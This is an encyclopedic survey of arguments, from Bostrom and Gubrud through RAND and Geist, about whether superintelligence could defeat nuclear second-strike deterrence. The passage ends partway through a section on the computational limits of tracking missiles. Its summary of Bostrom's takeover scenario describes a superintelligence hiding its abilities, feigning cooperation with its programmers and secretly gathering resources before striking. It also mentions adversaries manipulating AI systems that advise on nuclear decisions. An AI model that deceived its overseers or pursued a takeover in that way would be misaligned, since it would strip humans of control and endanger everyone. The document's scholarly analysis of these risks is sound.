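# Claims that superintelligence could neutralize nuclear deterrence, 2014 to 2026

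## What nuclear deterrence rests on, and what it would mean to neutralize it

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking, or from pressing too hard on a vital interest, by threatening nuclear retaliation. Since about 2014, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a state with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could escape that threat. It might find and destroy the rival's weapons, shoot them down in flight, or win over the people who control them, and so impose its will on a country with thousands of warheads. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is the best-known version of the argument. Many nuclear specialists doubt it, as do some AI writers who otherwise expect enormous change. The dispute is partly about what AI will be able to do, but a good deal of it is about what deterrence requires,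 which people have debated since the 1950s.

A nuclear deterrent lets a country resist much stronger rivals, which shows how much is at stake in neutralizing it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, where he appeared with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, he said, and US conventional forces are far stronger, yet the US loses its leverage on any issue Russia cares about enough to raise the risk of nuclear war. The US and South Korea together have roughly a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but they still struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Between nuclear powers, he said, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power.

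### Striking second

In the 1950s, many commentators assumed that owning hydrogen bombs was enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that aggression would be folly for the Russians even if they had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) replied that Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the ten bombs would reach their targets. It argued that deterrence depends on the ability to "strike second", which means retaliating after being attacked. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force. He calculated that even if the bombers were spread over ten sites and kept in the strongest shelters imaginable, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

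Second-strike capability is the modern term for the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a comment on the essay, concluded that a country should count what it "would have left" after an attack, not what it has before one. By the 1960s, U.S. officials spoke in these terms. A 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's assurance that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet target system. When each of two rivals can destroy the other even after being struck first, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, also known as mutual assured destruction.

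The size of an arsenal still matters. A larger force usually has more weapons left after an attack, and Wohlstetter himself complained about writers who thought quantity irrelevant. But a large arsenal that an enemy can hit may deter less than a small one it cannot find. Britain has about 225 warheads, and the roughly 40 at sea on a single submarine at any given time provide most of its deterrence against a surprise attack.

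### The arsenals in 2026

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian. Their figures for the three states that dominate the AI debate are below. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes usable warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

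| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34, very uncertain |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Total, with retired warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | about 475 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

Outsiders now have less information about US and Russian strategic weapons. New START, the treaty that limited these weapons and required the two countries to exchange data, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed cuts that November but announced no agreement, according to International Business Times' *Trump, Xi And Putin Hold 11,082 Nuclear Warheads* (2026).

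Silos are hardened underground launch tubes. They protect a missile well, but they cannot move, and satellites can photograph them. All 400 American land-based missiles are Minuteman IIIs in silos. The model was meant to serve for ten years but has served for more than five decades (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). One incoming missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, which is why Russia and the United States keep so many missiles ready to fire on short notice. China seems to be moving toward the same practice.

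Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry a missile between hiding places in tunnels or under bridges or netting. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy says is because Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles on their highways.

Submarines are the hardest to find, since they can stay underwater for months in an enormous, noisy ocean that blocks radar. An American boat carries 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so an attacker who missed one boat would leave 80 to 100 warheads intact.

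Bombers on their airfields are the most exposed nuclear forces. Crews can scatter them or take off on warning, but existing weapons can already hit them on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers in 2025.

China is unusual. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from the missiles that would carry them. Any assessment of a surprise attack therefore has to include the storage sites and the hours or days it takes to move warheads out of them. Descriptions of China's forces also date quickly. The Pentagon expects the country to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness.

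### Ways to defeat retaliation

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways for an attacker to defeat a second strike, each of which makes one of these hurdles impossible for the defender to clear.

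An attacker could neutralize deterrence by destroying the rival's weapons before the rival uses them. Strategists call a complete success a splendid first strike, and it is hard because the attacker has to destroy every weapon. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each of 11 submarines, roughly the number Russia has outside major refits, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of sinking all 11 is about 57%. At 99% per submarine, it is about 90%. The attacker must also destroy the missiles on trucks and in silos at nearly the same time. AI would help mainly by locating the weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) names better tracking of warheads, missiles and submarines as one way AI could undermine mutual assured destruction, and adds that the mere impression of such an ability might be enough. A government that believes its submarines can be tracked has reasons to make its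 forces ready to launch sooner, even if the belief is false.

An attacker could also block the order to retaliate. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications that detect an attack and carry that order; the American one has more than 150 systems. If bombing or hacking disables it, intact weapons may go unused. Governments have planned for this. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership had died. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay could be very useful to an attacker who is still hunting for missile trucks.

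Interception comes last in the sequence. Missile defences have under 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the right ones. Cost has been as much of an obstacle as physics. In the 1960s General Glenn Kent studied every programme the Pentagon had for limiting the damage of a Soviet attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. He found, as the memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* recounts, that the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment more cheaply by launching a larger attack. The US then shifted its policy towards securing its own second strike. Several of the AI arguments in effect depend on this cost ratio reversing.

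An attacker could combine these methods. If a first strike destroyed 90% of Russia's deployed warheads, the defences would face about 180 instead of 1,796, and fewer if some crews never received the order to launch. Because partial successes multiply, a case against each method alone does not fully rule out using them together.

An attacker could also try to neutralize deterrence by influencing the people who make nuclear decisions, which would not require finding submarines or disabling any weapons. The Naval Institute article describes deterrence as a matter of understanding as well as capability, and an attacker could try to change what a leader understands. A leader might be persuaded, bribed, blackmailed, replaced by someone friendlier or given bad advice. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that commanders under pressure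 will trust an algorithm's menu of options over their own judgement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems. If both concerns are right, an enemy could influence a nuclear decision by manipulating the AI system that advises on it. This falls short of showing that a superintelligence could persuade a government not to retaliate.

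### Disarming a rival, being safe from it, and gaining by it

"Neutralize" can mean several things, and writers switch between them. A disarming capability is the ability to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces. Invulnerability is safety from any retaliation the rival can still attempt. A usable advantage is superiority that leaders would trust and act on, and that yields the political result they want.

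A state with the disarming capability could still be vulnerable. Even if it destroyed every missile, submarine and bomber its rival owned, the rival's agents might already have hidden a small nuclear device in one of the attacker's ports. Winter-Levy raises smuggled weapons of this kind, along with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, which would pass underneath even a perfect missile shield.

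Specialists have never agreed on how much safety is enough, which is a political question. Most academics hold that if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal gets through, the attacker has lost whatever it hoped to win. US governments have long preferred damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a rival's forces can do without expecting to eliminate it. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and a state that could limit its losses to two might be able to make credible threats.

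The United States was once invulnerable to nuclear retaliation without gaining an advantage it could use. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, it had the world's only nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to dictate terms to Moscow. Winter-Levy explains this restraint by saying that American leaders doubted the public would support a preemptive strike, and that they did not want another war or to be the aggressor in one. The comparison is slightly imperfect because no rival in 1945 was racing to end the American lead within months, and a government that feared losing its chance might act more aggressively.

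The other difficulty is whether leaders would trust the system. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Nobody can rehearse the attack, and a mistake could destroy the country. The game-theory paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the same result algebraically. A state needs a larger gain to justify striking first when the second strike is more credible. But Wohlstetter warned against resting deterrence on doubt. The side that strikes first picks the moment and can study the defender's weaknesses for years, so the defender can't judge the attacker's uncertainty by its own. If superintelligence affects deterrence at all, it could plausibly start by reducing the attacker's uncertainty.

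### Superintelligence and the size of a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all such work, including weapons research and intelligence analysis. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because AI development is itself cognitive work. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement would speed up the research that produces the next. The rapid progress that would follow is called an intelligence explosion. Kimball quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research".

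This is why the length of a lead matters so much. At an ordinary pace, a country twelve months behind has somewhat worse software. If an intelligence explosion packs ten years of progress into one, that country is a decade behind in technology. Winter-Levy reduces the problem to whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a first strike might look possible for a time.

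Adapting can be very slow. Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman III, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that timescales like these might leave a defender unable to keep up with an adversary whose science had sped up, although it also suggests that AI would help the defender find new ways to retaliate. But some adaptations, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving, are quick and cheap and need no advanced AI.

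The leading state also has to build things. With a six-month lead and today's factories, it could get much better at analysing its satellite images or break into more networks, but it could hardly deploy sensors across an ocean or build a national missile shield. Large hardware projects like these become feasible with several years, or with robots that build much faster than people do. Rivals would see such projects coming, and they can do a lot in several years. China, for example, roughly doubled its warhead stockpile in about five. A breakthrough in analysing data that a state already collects might give no outward sign, so rivals could fail to notice a short lead, although it allows the least construction.

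## 2014 to 2019: Bostrom and the argument from weapons not yet invented

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines are far more intelligent than people. It contains little about nuclear weapons, but it gave later writers a general argument that nuclear deterrence could fail because a superintelligence would invent things nobody can now foresee, some of which might make existing arsenals obsolete. Writers on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way for tiny machines to build products atom by atom, had made similar arguments since the 1980s.

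### Nanotechnology and the nuclear stalemate

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. Drexler thought that the first state with assemblers could quickly create a decisive military force. He also thought that nanomachines and AI, unlike nuclear weapons, which can only destroy, could help a government take over a territory and run it. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, mentions "engines of destruction" that could devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war, but matching the destructive power of a nuclear arsenal is much easier than defeating one.

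Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) dealt directly with deterrence. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. It is one of the earliest texts to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he defined as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He thought such AI might create the same military dangers as molecular assemblers, even if assemblers never worked, because a production system that needs no people can in principle reproduce itself.

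Gubrud suggested that advanced assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started its military build-up an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind and face sixteen times as many machines as it had.

He described several ways this production could break the nuclear stalemate. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population and build interceptors in almost any number. Tiny sensors could fill the oceans so that missile submarines could no longer hide, and devices the size of insects could slip into a rival's territory and quietly disable its weapons. He thought a nation with a sufficient lead could eventually disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. This is close to the full claim that AI writers made decades later.

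But Gubrud thought it implausible that any nation would get so far ahead. He expected a lead of a few years at most, during which nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent, and he doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large arsenal. He also thought that people who imagine future wars tend to assume that their own weapons will work perfectly and that the enemy will neither take simple precautions nor catch up. A lagging nuclear power could use old technology to hide its weapons better, design new ones to get through defences, or build far more of them. He estimated that China or India could have tens of thousands of warheads within about a decade if they felt threatened, and that the United States could have hundreds of thousands.

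Gubrud writes in his conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete". He meant that rivals of roughly equal strength, all with nanotechnology, could not keep a stable armed peace, rather than that one country would dominate. Their forces would be in such close contact at sea and in space that whoever fired first would gain an advantage. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly argues that a balance like the Cold War's would be unlikely if many countries could stockpile powerful weapons cheaply.

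Bostrom was more inclined to expect a single winner. In August 1997 he wrote on an email list that it was "very dubious" to assume that the first power with nanotechnology would not gain world dominion. Mark Grant replied in *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997) with a parody in which people in parallel universes made the same prediction about the first nuclear power in 1937 and the first gunpowder power in 1337. The parody is a fair warning, since this kind of prediction has failed before. But Bostrom's later argument depends on AI speeding up the invention of whatever comes next, which neither gunpowder nor the bomb did.

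### From a fast takeoff to world domination

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for an AI project to achieve "complete world domination". Complete domination has to include nuclear-armed rivals, so a project with this advantage must by definition have some way to counter their weapons, though the definition doesn't specify what it is.

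He thought that a project could gain this advantage through a fast takeoff, meaning a very quick passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. He modelled the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Early on, human researchers supply nearly all the effort, but the AI's share grows as it improves.

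In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human effort stays constant at *c*, and the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence *I*. At first, *I* grows at the rate *c* × *I* and doubles every 18 months. The AI then begins to contribute effort equal to its own intelligence, and the rate becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. From the moment the AI contributes as much as all the humans, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, and it is a thousand times more capable within 18 months. Bostrom did not offer this as a forecast. The result depends heavily on improvement continuing to get easier, which he expected to stop near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

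A takeoff doesn't have to be that fast to leave one project with the only superintelligence. Bostrom looked at six strategic technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the leader was between one month and five years ahead of its nearest rival. If a takeoff lasts a week, a project with even the shortest of these leads would finish before its rival started. In his example of a slower takeoff, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI drives its own progress, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have superintelligence while its rival was still three months short of self-driven progress. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable the competing projects. The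 example doesn't show how the leader would deal with a nuclear arsenal during the six months when it could have the only superintelligence.

For that, Bostrom's book relies on what he calls superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, lists all six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom linked technology research to the creation of a powerful military force and of surveillance systems, hacking to the hijacking of infrastructure and military robots, and strategizing to overcoming intelligent opponents. An AI has the technology research superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. This standard is relative, so meeting it doesn't mean that a particular invention is possible. An AI with this superpower still couldn't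 find a cheap way to track submarines if physics rules one out.

Bostrom's takeover scenario shows how the AI's superpowers might work together. After the AI has improved itself to superintelligence, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities from its programmers, pretending to be cooperative, and acquiring computing power, money and human helpers. It acts openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, perhaps starting with a sudden strike using a weapon it has designed and already put in place. Bostrom's examples involve self-replicating nanotechnology. He said the AI could also hijack political processes or hack into existing weapons, but thought those routes might be needlessly slow. He warned readers not to fixate on the details, which he considered unknowable.

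The AI in this story acts for itself, against humanity as a whole. It has no cities to lose, and nobody knows an enemy exists until the attack begins. A government that used superintelligence against a nuclear rival would have a population to protect, and its rival would already be watching it. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence about what states could do than about what a hostile AI could do.

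### How much Bostrom said about nuclear arsenals

In the chapters on decisive strategic advantage and takeover, Bostrom never discusses how a superintelligence would find submarines, stop missiles in flight or block an order to retaliate. He does consider whether the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s amounted to a decisive military advantage. The closest he comes to describing a disarming capability is a thought experiment about a nation so advanced that it could safely disarm all others "at the press of a button", without killing anyone. He calls such superiority "almost magical". He is asking whether a leader would use an overwhelming advantage, and he assumes the button to argue that a first strike becomes more tempting as its drawbacks shrink.

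In a later chapter, Bostrom argued that digital decision-makers would be hard to deter if they kept backup copies of themselves. Even if a retaliatory strike killed nine-tenths of their population, they could restore the dead at once and rebuild the infrastructure. The argument does not apply to a country whose citizens are human.

Bostrom also expected that a powerful state might destroy a foreign AI project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. Nuclear weapons could thus still deter attacks on the leading project before it reached superintelligence.

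Bostrom wrote that a project controlling the first superintelligence would "probably" have a decisive strategic advantage. He did not estimate the chance that such a project could disarm a nuclear power, so anyone who cites the book for that is making their own inference.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, one participant suggested that the first atomic bombs might have been enough for the United States to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if it surprised the world. Without such rapid progress,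 he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

*Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum discussion site, adds that domination may require much more than the threat of destruction, including safety from any existing or future attack. By that stricter standard, the ability to disarm rivals would not be enough without invulnerability.

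### The safe first strike

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses retaliation in more detail, although the passage doesn't mention AI. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't.

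One candidate is a "safe first strike", his term for a situation in which whoever attacks first survives relatively unharmed. The Cold War came closer to this in its early years, before both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability in the mid-1960s. American war plans in those years leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Submarines did the most to make a second strike secure, because strategists believed that no attacker could destroy them all at once. The United States also kept some of its bombers in the air around the clock for a time, but this was expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Enough missiles in silos might survive an attack, but they might also be able to disarm the other side. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles on road-mobile launchers until 1985.

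Bostrom then imagined a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were very hard to detect, so nobody could fire back on warning. Nuclear weapons in this world were also more fragile, so one explosion would destroy others over a much wider area. A secure second strike might then have been impossible, and each side would have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. Leaders' belief that striking first was safe could have been enough to prompt an attack, even if the belief was wrong. War planners at the time largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter, which might have ruined the attacker too.

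Bostrom makes a good case in this passage that mutual vulnerability depends on facts about technology that can change, but he doesn't show that they will. Better AI could plausibly make submarines easier to track. It would not make a rival's warheads more fragile, although more accurate missiles would have a similar effect. In the scenario he imagines, either side could win by striking first, whereas the argument about superintelligence requires an advantage that only one side has. Bostrom also remarked in the same paper that technology to protect against nuclear explosions may not be possible. If he was right, a state with superintelligence would have to stop nearly every warhead from reaching it.

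### What unknown inventions can prove

Bostrom never set out a complete argument against nuclear deterrence, but his two works suggest one:

1. AI systems that do research give the leading state many years' worth of scientific progress over its rivals in a short time.
2. This progress includes military technologies that nobody has thought of today.
3. At least one of them allows the leader to destroy, disable or withstand its rivals' nuclear forces before they can adapt.

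An intelligence explosion would supply the scientific lead, and decades of extra progress would almost certainly bring military surprises. But a surprising weapon would not necessarily defeat a nuclear arsenal. Gubrud recounts that in the three decades after the Cuban missile crisis, engineers made missiles more accurate, then easier to protect, then more lethal against each other, yet mutual vulnerability remained.

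No one can refute an appeal to unknown inventions, because whenever a critic shows that one method would fail, a supporter can say that a superintelligence would think of a better one. For the same reason, the appeal gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of a successful disarming weapon at 5% and someone who puts it at 80% could both accept everything Bostrom wrote. The argument is still a reason not to be certain that nuclear forces could withstand an opponent fifty years ahead technologically. But a government deciding how much to risk in an AI race would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

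Unknown inventions could also help the defender, for example with new ways to hide or deliver weapons. If the leader has a long lead, its AI would probably discover these first. But the defender has the easier task, because only a small part of its arsenal has to survive and many of the countermeasures Gubrud listed require no discoveries. The attacker also has to deal with whatever the defender has changed in the meantime. A secret attack shifts the balance toward the attacker, because a state that does not know about the sabotage devices in its missile bases has no reason to change anything.

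Someone also has to build the invention. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or plant operators. Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten such work radically by improving manufacturing, and his takeover scenario is so fast because it relies on nanotechnology. But Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, note that atomically precise manufacturing does not exist and may not be feasible. Without it, the leader would need larger and slower factories, which are harder to hide.

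The best reply on Bostrom's side is that experts have a poor record of judging what is impossible. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States had atomic bombs, though President Roosevelt had remained sceptical that the project would work even after it reached full scale. A nuclear specialist's inability to imagine how deterrence could fail is therefore weak evidence that it will hold.

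It is also weak evidence that deterrence will fail. People remember the dismissals that turned out to be wrong and forget the many that were right. Szilard had a specific mechanism that other physicists could check, whereas the argument from unknown inventions has none.

Surprises can also hurt the side with the new weapon. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. The explosion destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but nobody can rehearse a disarming attack, so a leader might discover one only during the attack.

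## 2017 to 2023: the first answers from nuclear specialists

While Bostrom was writing about inventions nobody can foresee, nuclear specialists were arguing over whether existing technology had already made arsenals easier to destroy. Hardly any of them discussed superintelligence, but they disagreed about how well a state can hide its weapons from a rival with better sensors and computers. The later claims about AI depend heavily on the answer.

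### Accurate missiles and better sensors

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press went furthest towards the view that deterrence was eroding. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that new technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Their argument didn't depend on superintelligence, and the Belfer Center's policy brief based on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, mentions AI only in a list of technologies that add to the effects of accuracy and sensing.

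The evidence on accuracy is strong. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed the newer warheads at 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 missiles intact. Two per silo would leave about two missiles, with a 13% chance of leaving none. Three per silo would raise that chance to 82%.

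Cold War planners could not count on a third warhead, because the explosion of an earlier one might destroy or deflect it, a problem strategists call fratricide. The Prague political scientist Jan Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, his review of the article, that better accuracy largely removes this problem. If every warhead that arrives hits its target, a silo survives only when its warhead failed on the way. Nothing has exploded there, so the next warhead has a clear path.

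Greater accuracy also reduces the number of people an attack kills. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a hard target grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the average miss allows a warhead an eighth as powerful to destroy the same target. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that the average miss of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, which cuts the required power to about a sixty-fourth. Smaller warheads exploding higher in the air would produce little fallout, and Press thinks lower casualties might make leaders less reluctant to strike first.

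Lieber and Press had weaker evidence that hidden forces had become vulnerable. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argued that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors had since made the job much easier, and they modelled how well such sensors could cover North Korea's roads. But Ludvik pointed to a footnote in which they admitted that the result does not carry over directly to Russia or China. Russia is about 140 times the size of North Korea. For submarines, Lieber and Press relied on Cold War history. At times the United States was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how vulnerable its submarines were. Current data are secret, so Ludvik considered their argument about modern submarines partly speculative.

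Several physicists objected in letters published in 2018. Alvin Saperstein thought that, given the known laws of physics, no improvement in sensors would prevent submarines from retaliating. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted the figures on silos but complained that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in finding nuclear forces without comparing them with improvements in hiding them. Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures can work, which was why rich countries would find it easier than poor ones to keep their forces safe. The Belfer Center brief likewise says that the most powerful countries should still be able to deploy forces that survive.

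Lieber and Press conceded that weak nuclear states were becoming vulnerable to strong ones. Believers in a large AI advantage could argue that superintelligence would make Russia or China as vulnerable as North Korea. It might close the gap in analysis and planning, but Russia would still have its territory and its submarines. Even weak states' vulnerability has not been enough to bring on an attack so far, since Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming small nuclear rivals in several crises but have never done it.

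### What the RAND workshops made of superintelligence

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) reports on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to discuss how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040.

The first workshop brought 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, to Santa Monica. They worked from four imagined futures, one of which began with the collapse of New START, and looked for uses of AI that the nuclear powers in each might want. They expected advanced AI to be destabilizing, but supposed that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter. The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track its rival's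 retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce fakes that a second network can't distinguish from the real thing. The group thought that most machine learning is inherently vulnerable to such deception, so a state could use it to keep its launchers hidden.

The third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, several of them from the Pentagon and the State Department. They considered how to stop an enemy from tracking American forces, and preferred attacking the enemy's sensors and communications to attacking its AI.

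Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

| | AI that is very capable but still makes mistakes | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Too little data, and problems too complex even for advanced AI | Unlikely to exist, but probably safer than humans |
| Alarmists | Systems that barely work would still frighten rivals, and could fail in use | Bound to come eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
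| Subversionists | An enemy could trick it, which might cause a disaster or reassure the side being watched | Hard to trick, and hard for people to control |

The paper covers superintelligence only briefly. Following Bostrom, it describes a superintelligence that either solves humanity's problems or destroys humanity. A benevolent one would save people from nuclear war, and a hostile one would have many ways to kill everybody besides nuclear strikes. Nuclear strategy becomes trivial in both cases, so Geist and Lohn concentrated on AI that falls short of superintelligence. They also noted that most AI experts in 2017 did not regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable. Nine years later, leading technologists warned that they might be close to automating AI research.

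The camps did not consider a government that controls a superintelligence and wants to use it against a nuclear-armed rival, so the workshops are not evidence about whether deterrence would survive in that case. Later specialists often narrowed the subject similarly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an overview of the debate, sets AGI aside and focuses on algorithms built for specific tasks.

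One result from the paper does bear on superintelligence. RAND had modelled attacks on mobile missile launchers and found that even after an attacker locates a launcher, it can drive away while the missile is in flight. Even with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three of the more powerful American submarine warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough if fired from close by, but the other side would probably notice the attacker moving them into position. Better planning can't shorten the flight, though a more intelligent planner might design a missile that follows the launcher.

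### Geist's case that the search may be intractable

The United States had already tried in the late 1980s to use the AI of the time to target Soviet mobile missiles, in a project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible within the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), by the strategist Paul Bracken, revived the idea, this time using AI to combine data from many kinds of sensor, though Bracken also described the missiles and the methods of hunting them as evolving together.

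Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, argues that these hopes keep failing for reasons rooted in computer science. The Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin explains the reasoning in his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), starting with unreliable data. Sensors break and enemies plant false reports, so an analyst needs some theory about which data to ignore. More data can't fully settle that, because the new data might be unreliable too.

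Geist also argues that interpreting the data could take too long. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of them out, but they also give the computer more to reconcile, and in the worst case the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. A problem is intractable for a commander who has an hour if a computer would need a billion years to solve it, even if it is solvable in principle.

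For example, suppose a satellite photographs ten identical missile trucks at noon and again an hour later, and an attacker wants to work out which truck went where, perhaps because some are decoys. The first truck could be any of the ten in the later picture, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, which gives about 3.6 million possible matchings. A third picture multiplies the total by another 3.6 million, to about 13 trillion. With twenty trucks, just two pictures allow more than two billion billion matchings.

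A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy to solve. With two pictures, standard algorithms quickly find the best matching, such as the one with the least total driving, without listing the others. With three or more, the attacker may want to judge each truck's whole path, for example by whether its speed and route make sense together. The general problem is then NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists, in which case a superintelligence could not find one either.

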